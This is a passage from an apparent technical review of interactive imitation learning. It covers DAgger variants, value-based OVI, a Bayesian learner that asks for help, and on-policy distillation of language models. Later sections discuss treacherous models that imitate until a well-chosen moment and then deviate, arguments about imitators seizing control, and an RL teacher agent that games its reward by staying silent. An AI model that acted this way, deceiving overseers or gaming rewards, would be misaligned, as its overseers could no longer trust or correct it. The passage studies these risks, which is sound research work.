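The shares in the last column overstate how much CRSAIL reduced queries, because DAgger kept querying the expert about every state long after it had reached the expert's level. To reach that level, CRSAIL needed about 11%, 45% and 63% as many queries as DAgger. In the hopping task, an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, made fewer queries overall than CRSAIL (27.6% of DAgger's total), but only 22 of its 25 runs reached the expert's level, compared with 24 for CRSAIL.

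States in these tasks consisted of 9 to 23 numbers. Distance is a reasonable measure of novelty for such states, but it would be much worse for raw camera images. There is also no firm guarantee of how often the learner will ask, because the theory behind the threshold assumes that states keep coming from the same source, while the policy that produces them keeps changing. And since CRSAIL queries the expert after the episode ends, a human expert would again have to label states without being in control.

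Robots that hand over control avoid that problem, but they have to choose the right moment. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated drawer task in which the robot had trouble with an unfamiliar grasp. With the same number of expert actions in the training data, the retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert took over at step 80. Many of the expert's actions in the immediate takeover were movements the robot could already make. If the takeover comes too late, the expert must first undo the robot's mistake.

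Their method monitors the signals inside the robot's neural network and requests help when they differ from those recorded in successful demonstrations by more than a threshold. It adjusts this threshold after each takeover. If the expert's first movement reverses the robot's last one, the method lowers the threshold so that the next request comes earlier. If the robot would have moved as the expert did, the method raises it. With equal numbers of expert actions, the method had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 simulated settings, where a scripted program stood in for the human expert.

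## When queries beat recorded demonstrations

For years, theorists explained the benefit of querying the expert by how loss grows with the length of the task. In a task of T steps, the loss from copying recorded behaviour could grow with T², while DAgger's loss grew only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from mistakes. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that much of this gap came from how theorists had analysed copying. If a learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same rule at every step, queries cannot improve on recordings in the worst case. In 2026, Viano and colleagues found a different benefit of querying. A learner too small to represent the expert's policy can still match the expert's reward if it can represent the values of the expert's actions, but it must query the expert to do so.

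### Counting mistakes per episode

Behaviour cloning is the supervised copying of recorded actions. Foster and colleagues studied a version that uses the logarithmic loss. From a class Π of policies, the learner picks the one with the smallest total of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded steps, where a is the expert's action in state s. A step adds 0 to the total if the policy gave the expert's action probability 1, and 0.69 if it gave that action probability 0.5.

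In the older analysis, a learner given n recorded episodes has an error rate per step of at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1−δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. An error rate of ε per step can reduce the expected total reward by up to R·T·ε, where R is the highest possible total reward of an episode. Substituting the first bound for ε gives a loss of up to about R·T·log(|Π|/δ)/n. If each of the T steps can earn up to 1, then R = T and this bound grows as T².

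Each bound is tight, but in different situations. The error rate per step can stay near 1/n if mistakes are clustered, for example if the learner gets every step wrong in one episode out of n. It then loses at most R in that episode. Mistakes do the most damage when they are spread out, so that a single one ruins each episode. But a policy that errs in many episodes disagrees with many of the recordings, so the learner can rule it out.

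The two-state problem, with its rewarding state and dead end, shows how quickly this happens. A policy that leaves the rewarding state with probability 0.01 per step looks almost right at any single step, but it has a 63% chance of leaving within 100 steps. Each recorded episode in which the expert stays for 100 steps adds about 1 to this policy's logarithmic loss and nothing to that of a policy that always stays. After ten such episodes, the recordings are about 23,000 times as likely under the policy that always stays as under the one that sometimes leaves.

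The proof uses a distance between policies, ρ, which is the probability that they choose different actions at least once in an episode. For a deterministic expert, it has three steps:

1. The learner's loss is at most R·ρ, because it earns as much as the expert in any episode without a disagreement and loses at most R in the others.
2. The distance ρ is the same whichever policy controls the episode. The chance of complete agreement is a sum over all possible episodes of the transition probabilities times both policies' action probabilities, and swapping the policies doesn't change it. The proof can therefore move from the learner's states to the expert's without an extra factor of T.
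3. The policy with the smallest logarithmic loss is the one that makes the recorded episodes most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood show that its distribution over whole episodes is then close to the expert's. The measure of closeness is the squared Hellinger distance, which is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n here, and ρ is at most four times as large.

Together these steps give

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

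The bound on the loss no longer depends on the number of steps in an episode. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 recorded episodes, the loss is at most 1.4% of R with 95% probability.

### One rule or a separate rule for each step

The horizon T can still enter through |Π|. If the learner applies the same rule at every step, log|Π| does not grow with T. For example, log|Π| is X·log A in a task with X states and A actions. If the learner may use a different rule at each step, log|Π| is T times as large.

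Foster and colleagues also analysed a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss. The table compares it with cloning when the expert is deterministic and the reward is at most 1 per step. Here b is the logarithm of the number of rules available at one step, and u is the recoverability. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Learner's policy | Loss from recorded demonstrations | Loss with DAgger |
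|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | T·b/n | u·T·b/n |
| A separate rule for each step | T²·b/n | u·T·b/n |

With 100 steps and u = 1, queries improve the bound by a factor of 100 if each step has its own rule, but not at all if all steps share one rule. The result is therefore compatible with the quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which concerns separate rules. In practice, imitation learners are nearly always neural networks that share parameters across steps.

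Using queries more cleverly would not change this without further assumptions about the policy class. For any n and T, there is a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1 in which every algorithm, with or without queries, loses at least a constant times T/n on average. In one example, each episode has a 1/n chance of starting in a rare state and, if it does, stays there for all T steps. The two candidate policies differ only in that state. After n episodes, the learner has about a 37% chance of never having seen it. It must then guess between the policies, and a wrong guess loses T in about one episode out of n. Queries don't help, because the learner can ask only about states it reaches.

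A learner that could query the expert at any state would ask about the rare one immediately. Foster and colleagues also describe a task with an extra state that reveals which policy the expert follows. A learner that deliberately visits this state can match the expert after a few episodes. DAgger does not seek it out, so its loss remains on the order of T/n.

If the expert's policy is stochastic, the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, and in the worst case the learner again needs on the order of T² episodes. The lower bound for this case also applies to learners that query the expert.

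### Longer episodes in practice

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about horizons on Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward stayed at about 1. Each learner had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. For a given number of episodes, the loss in Walker2d hardly changed with episode length. In BeamRider, the loss fell slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples.

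The loss did grow with length when a small language model learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order, a task that becomes harder as the sequence gets longer. The norms of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of its complexity, also grew with length, which suggests that the learner needed a larger policy class. None of these experiments compared cloning with an interactive learner, so the conclusion about queries rests on the theory.

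### An expert that is hard to describe

The results above assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy (realizability). If the best policy in the class errs at a rate of ε per step on the expert's states, the loss can again reach R·T·ε. The factor of T disappears only under the stronger condition that some policy in the class is close to the expert over whole episodes.

Even with realizability, the expert's policy may be so complicated that log|Π| is huge. Suppose an episode has two steps and starts in one of 1,000 rooms, each with two doors. One door leads to hall A, where any action earns 1. The other leads to hall B, where one of two buttons earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The door that leads to hall A varies from room to room. The expert knows the right button but always takes the door to hall A.

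A learner with recordings can copy the expert's choice of door in any room it has seen. In other rooms it takes the wrong door half the time and then presses the wrong button half the time, so it loses 0.25 on average. It needs recordings from most of the rooms, because there are 2^1000 possible rules for choosing doors. A learner that acts for itself and can query the expert will probably reach hall B within a few episodes. Once it has asked the expert which button to press there, it earns 1 whichever door it takes.

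Foster and colleagues prove that, in certain two-step problems, DAgger matches the expert after a number of episodes that does not depend on the size of the problem, while learners that use recordings to choose a policy from the class can need arbitrarily many. Queries help here because they let the learner ignore the complicated part of the expert's behaviour.

### Asking what an action is worth

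DAgger still trains the learner to copy the expert's door in every room, although the choice doesn't matter once the learner knows the button. Feedback on the values of actions can remove this unnecessary work. AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, collects such feedback by letting the expert finish what the learner starts. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the procedure:

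1. Let the current policy perform the task, and stop it at a random step.
2. Try an action there, then let the expert take over until the end.
3. Record the state, the step, the action and the total cost from that point on.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, and train a policy to choose actions with low recorded costs.

The more harm a disagreement with the expert does, the more it adds to the learner's training loss, and a harmless one adds nothing. But each episode yields only one example, and someone has to be able to measure the harm.

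According to *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018), AggreVaTe does not need a policy that copies the expert exactly, but it relies on the learner's class containing one whose choices are nearly as good as the expert's, on average, in the states that any sequence of the class's policies reaches. Foster and colleagues found that existing guarantees showed only that AggreVaTe is no worse than DAgger, and they proved that it can be better by an arbitrarily large factor when the expert's random choices are hard to imitate but its values are simple. In their example, adding the expert's values to recorded demonstrations does not help, because the learner needs those values in states that the expert avoids.

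### Matching values with OVI

Viano and colleagues wanted the benefits of values when the learner sees no rewards and the expert answers only with actions. Their algorithm, OVI, starts from a class 𝒬 of possible value functions that contains the expert's own, Q^E, but the learner doesn't know which one it is.

Values can be far easier to represent than policies. Viano and colleagues give the example of a robot whose camera also shows a television, which has no effect on its task. In their formal version, the robot sees a string of bits that hides one meaningful bit, and it has two safe actions and one unsafe action. Each safe action is worth 0.5 and the unsafe action is worth nothing. The expert uses the hidden bit to choose between the safe actions, so a learner has to decode that bit to copy the expert. With strings of 20 bits, a policy class that covers every possible way of hiding the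 bit needs at least 2^1,048,555 members. A single value function covers them all, because the safe actions are worth the same however the bit is hidden. Viano and colleagues note that the example concerns only how hard the expert is to describe, since a policy that always chose the same safe action would earn twice as much as their expert, which acts badly in the second step.

OVI is based on the second form of the performance difference lemma, which expresses the loss through the expert's values in the states the learner reaches. Since Q^E is in 𝒬, the loss is at most what the lemma would give if Q^E were replaced at each step by the function in 𝒬 that makes the loss largest. If no function in 𝒬 assigns much higher values to the expert's choices than to the learner's, the learner must earn nearly as much reward as the expert. Swamy and colleagues had used the same principle for their drone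 flying among trees.

The difficulty is that a change in the policy also changes the states in the average. OVI avoids this by learning one step of the task at a time:

1. For step h, run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and collect a batch of the states they reach.
2. Ask the expert for one action in each of these states.
3. Start with a policy for step h that chooses every action with equal probability.
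4. Find the function in 𝒬 that most favours the expert's answers over the current policy's choices in the batch.
5. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(η·Q(s,a)), where Q is that function and η a small learning rate, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, average the resulting policies and move on to step h + 1.

The states at step h depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which no longer change. So although the states come from the learner's behaviour, OVI has a fixed state distribution within each step, which simplifies the mathematics.

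In the television example, the first policy chooses the unsafe action a third of the time. The least favourable value function gives each safe action a value of 0.5, so each update raises their probabilities equally. Once the learning rates add up to 10, the probability of the unsafe action is about 0.3%. The learner never learns to decode the bit, so it still agrees with the expert's first action only half the time, but it loses almost no reward.

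To come within ε of the expert's value, OVI needs a number of queries on the order of

T⁵ · R⁴ · log A · log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. As a forecast, this is useless. With 100 steps, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factors T⁵ and ε⁴ alone give 10¹⁴ queries. A variant called OVI+ reduces the bound on queries to T³ · R² · log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε², though it still needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ practice runs in the environment. The significance of these bounds is that neither depends on the number of states or on the complexity of the expert's policy.

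### Why recordings cannot replace the questions

Viano and colleagues prove that the same guarantee is impossible with recorded demonstrations alone. They construct two-step problems with on the order of X states and a class 𝒬 of just two functions, one of which is always the expert's. Any learner that uses only recordings needs on the order of X/ε episodes to come within ε of the expert.

The rooms and halls show how this can happen. Both doors are worth 1 to an expert who knows the right button, so there are only two possible value functions, one for each button. But the recordings never include hall B, and they show the safe door only in the rooms they cover. Knowing the two functions doesn't help the learner until it asks which button the expert would press.

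Their other theorem concerns learners that derive policies directly from value functions, as many practical methods do. On some problems with three states, such a learner loses at least a quarter of the attainable reward, however many recordings it has. With a single room, the two doors have equal values, so a policy based on values has to open each door half the time. The learner then enters hall B in half of its episodes and presses the wrong button in half of those. Behaviour cloning would avoid this loss by copying the expert's choice of door. In 500 runs on the problem behind the theorem, SPOIL, a method that learns value functions from recordings, never closed the gap, while OVI did.

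Recordings can be enough if the expert's behaviour covers the states the learner will reach, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet.

Knowing the reward function is also not enough. Viano and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows it exactly and can query the expert may need on the order of X/ε episodes. The reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them, whereas the expert's value function contains both. A learner can also find out which actions lead to good states by modelling the environment. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) do this in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* by combining recordings with practice runs, without querying the expert.

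### Small networks in four control tasks

Viano and colleagues compared OVI with behaviour cloning, DAgger and SPOIL on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The expert for each task was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The learners also had two hidden layers, with 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2 neurons per layer. In CartPole, shrinking the layers from 64 neurons to 2 cuts the number of parameters from about 4,600 to about 20.

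The methods based on recordings received 10 expert episodes, and the interactive methods received 10 rounds of expert labels on their own episodes. The researchers ran every method with 50 random seeds and scaled the rewards so that the expert scored 1 and a very poor policy scored 0. In CartPole, for example, the expert earned 500 points and the poor policy earned 8.

With 64 neurons per layer, cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks. Their results got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI had the best average at every size and still did well with 2 neurons. SPOIL usually got worse faster than OVI, especially in CartPole and Acrobot. This fits the theory, because SPOIL requires the function class to contain the value functions of all the policies it may generate, while OVI requires only the expert's value function.

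The advantage had different causes in different tasks. In CartPole and Acrobot, the two methods that learn values beat the two that copy actions. In the pendulum and landing tasks, the two methods that query the expert did best.

Unlike the version in the theorem, the OVI tested here used a single network for all steps and added the expert's own episodes to the training data. The researchers used network size as a proxy for whether a network could represent the expert's value function, and did not check whether the small networks could. The results therefore agree with the theory but do not directly test its central assumption.

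### When exact values do not help

Another result seems to contradict these. Li's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies learning without the assumption that the policy class contains an optimal policy. In this result, the learner sees the rewards and can query an oracle for the exact value of any action under the expert's policy. AggreVaTe succeeds if the expert's policy is in the learner's class. If it is not, there are problems that no algorithm can solve with a reasonable number of samples.

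*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) describes a construction in which the expert is optimal and the best policy in the class earns exactly as much. The class has one policy for each sequence of T−1 bits. With T = 31 steps, this is about a billion policies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 21. If a bound like that of Foster and colleagues applied, a modest number of episodes would be enough.

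The oracle is less useful than it sounds because the learner must eventually act without it. While the learner can query the oracle, it can choose the highest-valued action in every state. But the environments in Li's thesis have so many states that a learner may never see the same one twice. To use values from one state in another, the learner needs an assumption about how the values in the two states are related.

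OVI makes this assumption through the class 𝒬. If 𝒬 has only two members, one informative answer determines the values in every state. In Li's problems, the learner has no such class. Any class containing the expert's value function for all of these problems must be enormous, because OVI's guarantee would otherwise let it solve them with a moderate number of queries. The condition for AggreVaTe must also fail. A policy in AggreVaTe's policy class may earn as much reward as the expert from the start of the task and still choose badly in states that other policies reach.

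The table shows what a learner can achieve in multi-step tasks, depending on what it knows in advance. "Yes" means that the amount of data needed grows moderately with the horizon, the accuracy and the logarithm of the class size.

| The learner has a small class that contains | Recordings only | Queries in its own states |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
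| The reward function only | No | No |
| A policy as good as the expert's, but not the expert's own | No | No, even with exact values |

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats the last row as a limit on computation and argues that imitation can still use data efficiently. The disagreement is probably about whether to count expert demonstrations or practice in the environment, since a learner may need few demonstrations but an impractical amount of practice.

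### Same reward, different behaviour

These results complicate the evaluation of a small learner meant to stand in for a larger expert. Viano and colleagues measured both reward and similarity to the expert in an extended version of the problem behind their theorems. OVI closed the gap in reward faster than DAgger, but its distribution over episodes stayed equally far from the expert's throughout. DAgger grew steadily more similar to the expert but took longer to earn as much reward. Ranking the two methods by agreement with the expert would have put them in the wrong order for reward.

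The same applies to abstractions. In the television example, DIBS would sort the robot's images into two groups whenever β is above 1, because the expert's actions differ between them. To find these groups, it must decode the hidden bit, which is the hard part of the task. A policy that treated all the images as one group would earn just as much reward, since it would choose at random between two equally good actions.

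A learner that departs from the expert in few episodes would do nearly as well as the expert under every reward function with a range of R, because the bound R·ρ holds for all of them. Matching the expert's reward does not guarantee this, and OVI's guarantee covers only the reward behind the value function in its class. For example, if entering hall B began to carry a penalty, the expert would lose no reward, because it never goes there. A learner that had matched the expert's reward by opening doors at random would be penalized in half of its episodes.

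## A learner that asks only when it is unsure

DAgger and OVI both train in episodes, so if the learner steers off the track, the next episode starts with an undamaged car. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study a learner that never restarts and has no separate training period. At any step, it can hand the decision to the expert. One of their examples is a sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can reset a relationship with a client, and a simulation would miss much of what clients want.

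This setting has no fixed state distribution. The state is the entire history of actions and observations, so no state comes up twice, and both the environment and the expert may react to any part of that history. When the learner asks, the expert acts in the environment at that step, unlike a person who labels images for DAgger.

### Taking the lowest probability

The learner works from a list of candidate policies, each a complete guess at how the expert behaves:

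1. Give each candidate a positive starting weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The list may be infinite.
2. Whenever the expert acts, multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that action, and rescale. Steps where the learner acted alone change nothing.
3. Rank the candidates by weight. Shortlist a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate above it.
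4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any shortlisted candidate gives it.
5. Take each action with that probability, and ask the expert with the probability left over.

Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped van, and α is 0.05.

| | Weight | Brake | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Candidate C | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
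| Learner acting alone | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The shortlist leaves out C because C's weight of 0.02 is less than 5% of the total. For each action, the learner takes the lower of the probabilities that A and B give. These add up to 0.7, so the learner asks the other 30% of the time. It never steers right on its own, because A gives that action a probability of zero.

If the expert answers by steering right, A's weight falls to zero, B's and C's rise to 0.78 and 0.22, and C joins the shortlist. In the same situation, the learner would now ask 60% of the time. If the expert brakes instead, the weights of A, B and C become 0.80, 0.20 and 0.003, and the learner would still ask 30% of the time. If the expert then braked four more times in a row, B would drop off the shortlist. The learner would follow A alone and never ask again, so it would never correct its mistake if B was correct. Under B, the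 expert has a 3% chance of braking five times in a row, so α has to be small.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency, where an expert recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features. There were 531,441 candidate policies, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. A client quit once the recommendations were 100 times more likely under someone else's tastes than under their own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked the expert about 487 times on average, and no client quit. Requests came up in three of every eight steps, so the expert handled about 4% of them.

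### How often it asks

Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of actions, and w the starting weight of the expert's true policy. The first theorem is

E[ Σ_t θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over an infinite life. A finite sum of cubes forces the probability of asking towards zero, but it doesn't cap the number of questions. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

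The bound is also very loose. For the travel agency with equal starting weights, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the cubes cannot sum to more than 32,768 in a run of that length.

A second theorem covers the danger in the car example. The true policy stays on the shortlist throughout the learner's life with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the travel agency, the chance of ever losing it was at most five in a billion. This guarantee is only useful if α is well below w, but a smaller α raises the bound on asking, which contains α⁻³. Together, the two theorems make that bound grow with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness. They suggest letting the expert make every decision for a while at the start, which would quickly raise the true policy's weight if many candidates disagree with it.

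### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

While the true policy is on the shortlist, the learner's own probability for any action is at most the expert's. Asking adds at most θ_t times the expert's probability, so the total is at most (1 + θ_t) times the expert's probability. If A is the true policy in the car example, the car steers left with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, which is 1.3 times the expert's 0.2.

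The main safety theorem follows from multiplying these factors over time. Let B be any event in the first t steps, and P_E(B) its probability if the expert had acted throughout. Let D be the part of B in which the true policy never leaves the shortlist, P_L(D) its probability when the learner acts, and s the right-hand side of the first theorem. Then

P_L(D) ≤ t²s / ( log( t²s / (27·P_E(B)) ) − 3·log log( 1 + t^(2/3)·s^(1/3) / (3·P_E(B)^(1/3)) ) )³.

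The bound shrinks towards zero as P_E(B) does. If the expert would never let B happen, the learner won't either unless it discards the true policy, which happens with probability at most α/w.

The theorem holds for every event B at once, including those that no designer thought of, so the algorithm doesn't need a list of disasters as input. The theorem also doesn't assume a limit on how bad an event can be. The bound of Foster and colleagues does assume a largest possible loss R, and a small average loss can still allow a rare catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep the probability of truly devastating events well below 1%, so raising one event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than raising another's from 1% to 2%.

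The theorem's bound is weak for events that are rare but possible. It is below 1 only if P_E(B) is less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.01 and 100 steps, the expert's probability would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound here. Since θ_t never exceeds 1, each step can at most double the probability of a run of events, so 100 steps can multiply it by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In this example the theorem gives the tighter bound only after about 360 million steps. If the learner asks with a probability of 1% at every step, the factor over 100 steps is only 2.7, so the learner may be much safer in practice than either bound implies.

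### The expert on the list

All of this requires the true policy to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often infeasible. In principle, the candidates could include every program that runs in linear time, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. A program that behaves exactly like a particular person would then have a very small starting weight.

Cohen announced the paper in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and the discussion there focused on this weight. The title refers to the worry that training may select a model with its own goals, which could copy the expert until a well-chosen moment and then do something else. One commenter objected that the paper avoided the problem by assuming the learner is a perfect Bayesian. The commenter withdrew the objection after others pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the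 training process, which can still select a bad model.

Another commenter's objection was harder to answer. Suppose there are N equally weighted candidates and N decisions. At one unknown decision, every wrong candidate proposes the same disastrous action. At each of the others, a single wrong candidate causes a false alarm. The learner can't tell the false alarms from the real one, so it has to ask N times. If the true policy's weight is below 2^(−10¹⁴), as the commenter guessed, the learner would have to ask more than 2^(10¹⁴) times, which is infeasible.

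Cohen replied that real candidates would rarely space out their errors so neatly. At first, each answer would eliminate a large share of the wrong candidates, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, the number would depend on the ratio of treacherous weight to true weight. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, sketched an algorithm along these lines for an expert who never acts at random. If the treacherous candidates together have weight at most ε and the true policy has weight at least δ, about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions are enough. The commenter accepted this but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, since a treacherous model has to compute both what the expert would do and when to deviate. The commenter answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, and the exchange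 ended there.

The theorems also compare the learner only with the expert, so a learner can meet their guarantees and still be reckless if the expert is. The stronger theorems require the environment and the expert to respond in the same way whoever chose the earlier actions. A client who can tell a machine from a person, and resents the machine, breaks this condition. The expert must also be available in time, which is difficult when a car is closing on a stopped van.

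### Judging similarity instead of weighing candidates

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object that Bayesian learners need a prior that contains the truth and an environment simple enough to make the calculations feasible. Their learner measures how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about, and assumes that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

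They prove that similarity alone is not enough. In the worst case, a learner that asks at a rate that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid it. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, their algorithm can ask less and less often while its total extra risk of catastrophe falls to zero.

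Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding disaster to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. The learner's average loss per step, compared with the mentor, tends to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. But learning is slow when situations have many dimensions. With n dimensions, the total loss grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, so with ten dimensions, halving the average loss takes about four million times as many steps.

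### An anchor for reinforcement learning

Computation is the other obstacle. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, say that nobody yet knows how to approximate the 2021 learner with a reasonable amount of computation. A small ensemble of models could replace the shortlist, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant candidates.

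Their paper also gives a new reason to want such a learner. Developers often train a language model to imitate people and then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its candidates, so in unfamiliar situations it gives some probability to actions the expert would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions common while increasing the divergence only slightly.

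To test this, the researchers had the language model Mixtral play a student. An agent that started out as Mixtral played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which drew empty replies that the scoring program rated as neutral. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's teaching 89% of the time. Even the 10-nat agent moved towards silence. A 10-nat limit allows behaviour that Mixtral would show once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that a real teacher behaves that way even that often.

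In theory, the asking learner closes this gap. It never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does, so an agent within 10 nats of the learner is also within 10 nats of the expert. Sometimes no action satisfies the limit, and the agent has to ask.

### Is plain imitation already safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even an imitator that never asks would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and one that gained total control and accepted extinction would be imitating them extremely poorly.

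Nobody has ever had such power, so the record can't show what a person would do with it. That weakens the argument if people hand an imitator powers no human has held. Otherwise the imitator would have to get them itself, and copying humans doesn't teach a method that no human has found.

Cohen and Hutter answer six published arguments, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking control of the rest. Paul Christiano's, from 2016, is closest to the dispute about treacherous candidates. A predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in a simulated world are producing its data, and those beings could insert a well-timed mistake. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to draw our world at random from some range of worlds, and that it is simpler to suppose the data comes straight from that range, without the beings. The asking learner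 doesn't depend on who is right, because as long as the true policy is on the shortlist, Christiano's beings could only make it ask more often.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn to do the first. Cohen and Hutter respond that the imitator has to fit all its data, and that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee X. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text predictor that takes itself to be the superintelligence in a story. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world.

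Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made two of the arguments. The first is that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, so it contains something with a goal, which would do better with more resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the calculation. The second is that a program that can simulate human planning must contain a planner. They answer that a planner inside a simulation produces a plan, but nothing in the program carries it out.

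The last argument adapts *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. An imitator might contain an agent that copies humans during training to protect its own goals, then pursues those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning. They also argue that during training such an agent would always approve the output of the part that simulates humans. A constant could do the same job, so further training should remove the agent. They do not consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

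Even if all six replies hold, they cover only imitation. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning a serious threat and want regulators to treat them differently from imitation learners. The best language models are trained with both methods, and if reinforcement learning turns out to be the only way to exceed human ability, the safety of imitation would not carry over to the systems that worry people most.

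## Language models that learn from a teacher model's scores

The learner that Cohen and colleagues designed limits its questions because its expert is a person, whose time is scarce. When the expert is another program, the learner can ask at every step. AI developers use such queries to train one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger or better trained. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and at each step the teacher gives its probabilities for the next word, given what the student has written so far.

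### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and an action is the next token. The policy is the model, since it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The transition adds the chosen token to the text, so a model that only writes text needs no simulator. The horizon is the length of the answer, which can be thousands of tokens.

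A single query returns the teacher's probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens. The teacher can also score a whole answer in one pass through its network, which takes much less computation than writing an answer of that length.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took the idea from DAgger. They recognized that distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, is imitation learning with an expert that can be queried. Older forms of distillation made little or no use of the ability to query the teacher.

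| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level distillation | The teacher | The tokens it chose |
| Supervised distillation | People or the teacher, in advance | Its probabilities at each position |
| On-policy distillation | The student, during training | Its probabilities at each position |

Sequence-level distillation is learning from recorded demonstrations. Supervised distillation adds queries, but only in the states of a fixed collection of texts. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm can mix the last two methods:

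1. Choose a batch of prompts.
2. With probability λ, let the student write the answers. Otherwise, take answers from the fixed collection.
3. Get the teacher's probabilities for every next token in these answers.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's, and go back to step 1.

With λ = 1, the student's loss is

L = E[ (1/n) · Σ_t KL(p_T(·|s_t) ‖ p_S(·|s_t)) ],

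where the average runs over prompts and the student's own answers, n is the number of tokens in an answer, s_t is the state before token t, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. DIBS minimises a similar average, but over the expert's states.

The student's weights affect the loss through its probabilities in each state and through the states it reaches. Agarwal and colleagues ignore the second effect by treating the state distribution as fixed during each update, which makes training stable and saves compute. The next update draws new states from the updated student.

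### Forward and reverse divergence

The loss above uses the forward KL divergence, from teacher to student. The reverse divergence, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's.

Suppose a student model is solving a quadratic equation and has written "We can". The teacher model continues with "factor" or "complete" (as in "complete the square") equally often, and occasionally with "guess". The student is too small to match these probabilities and can only approximate them in one of two ways.

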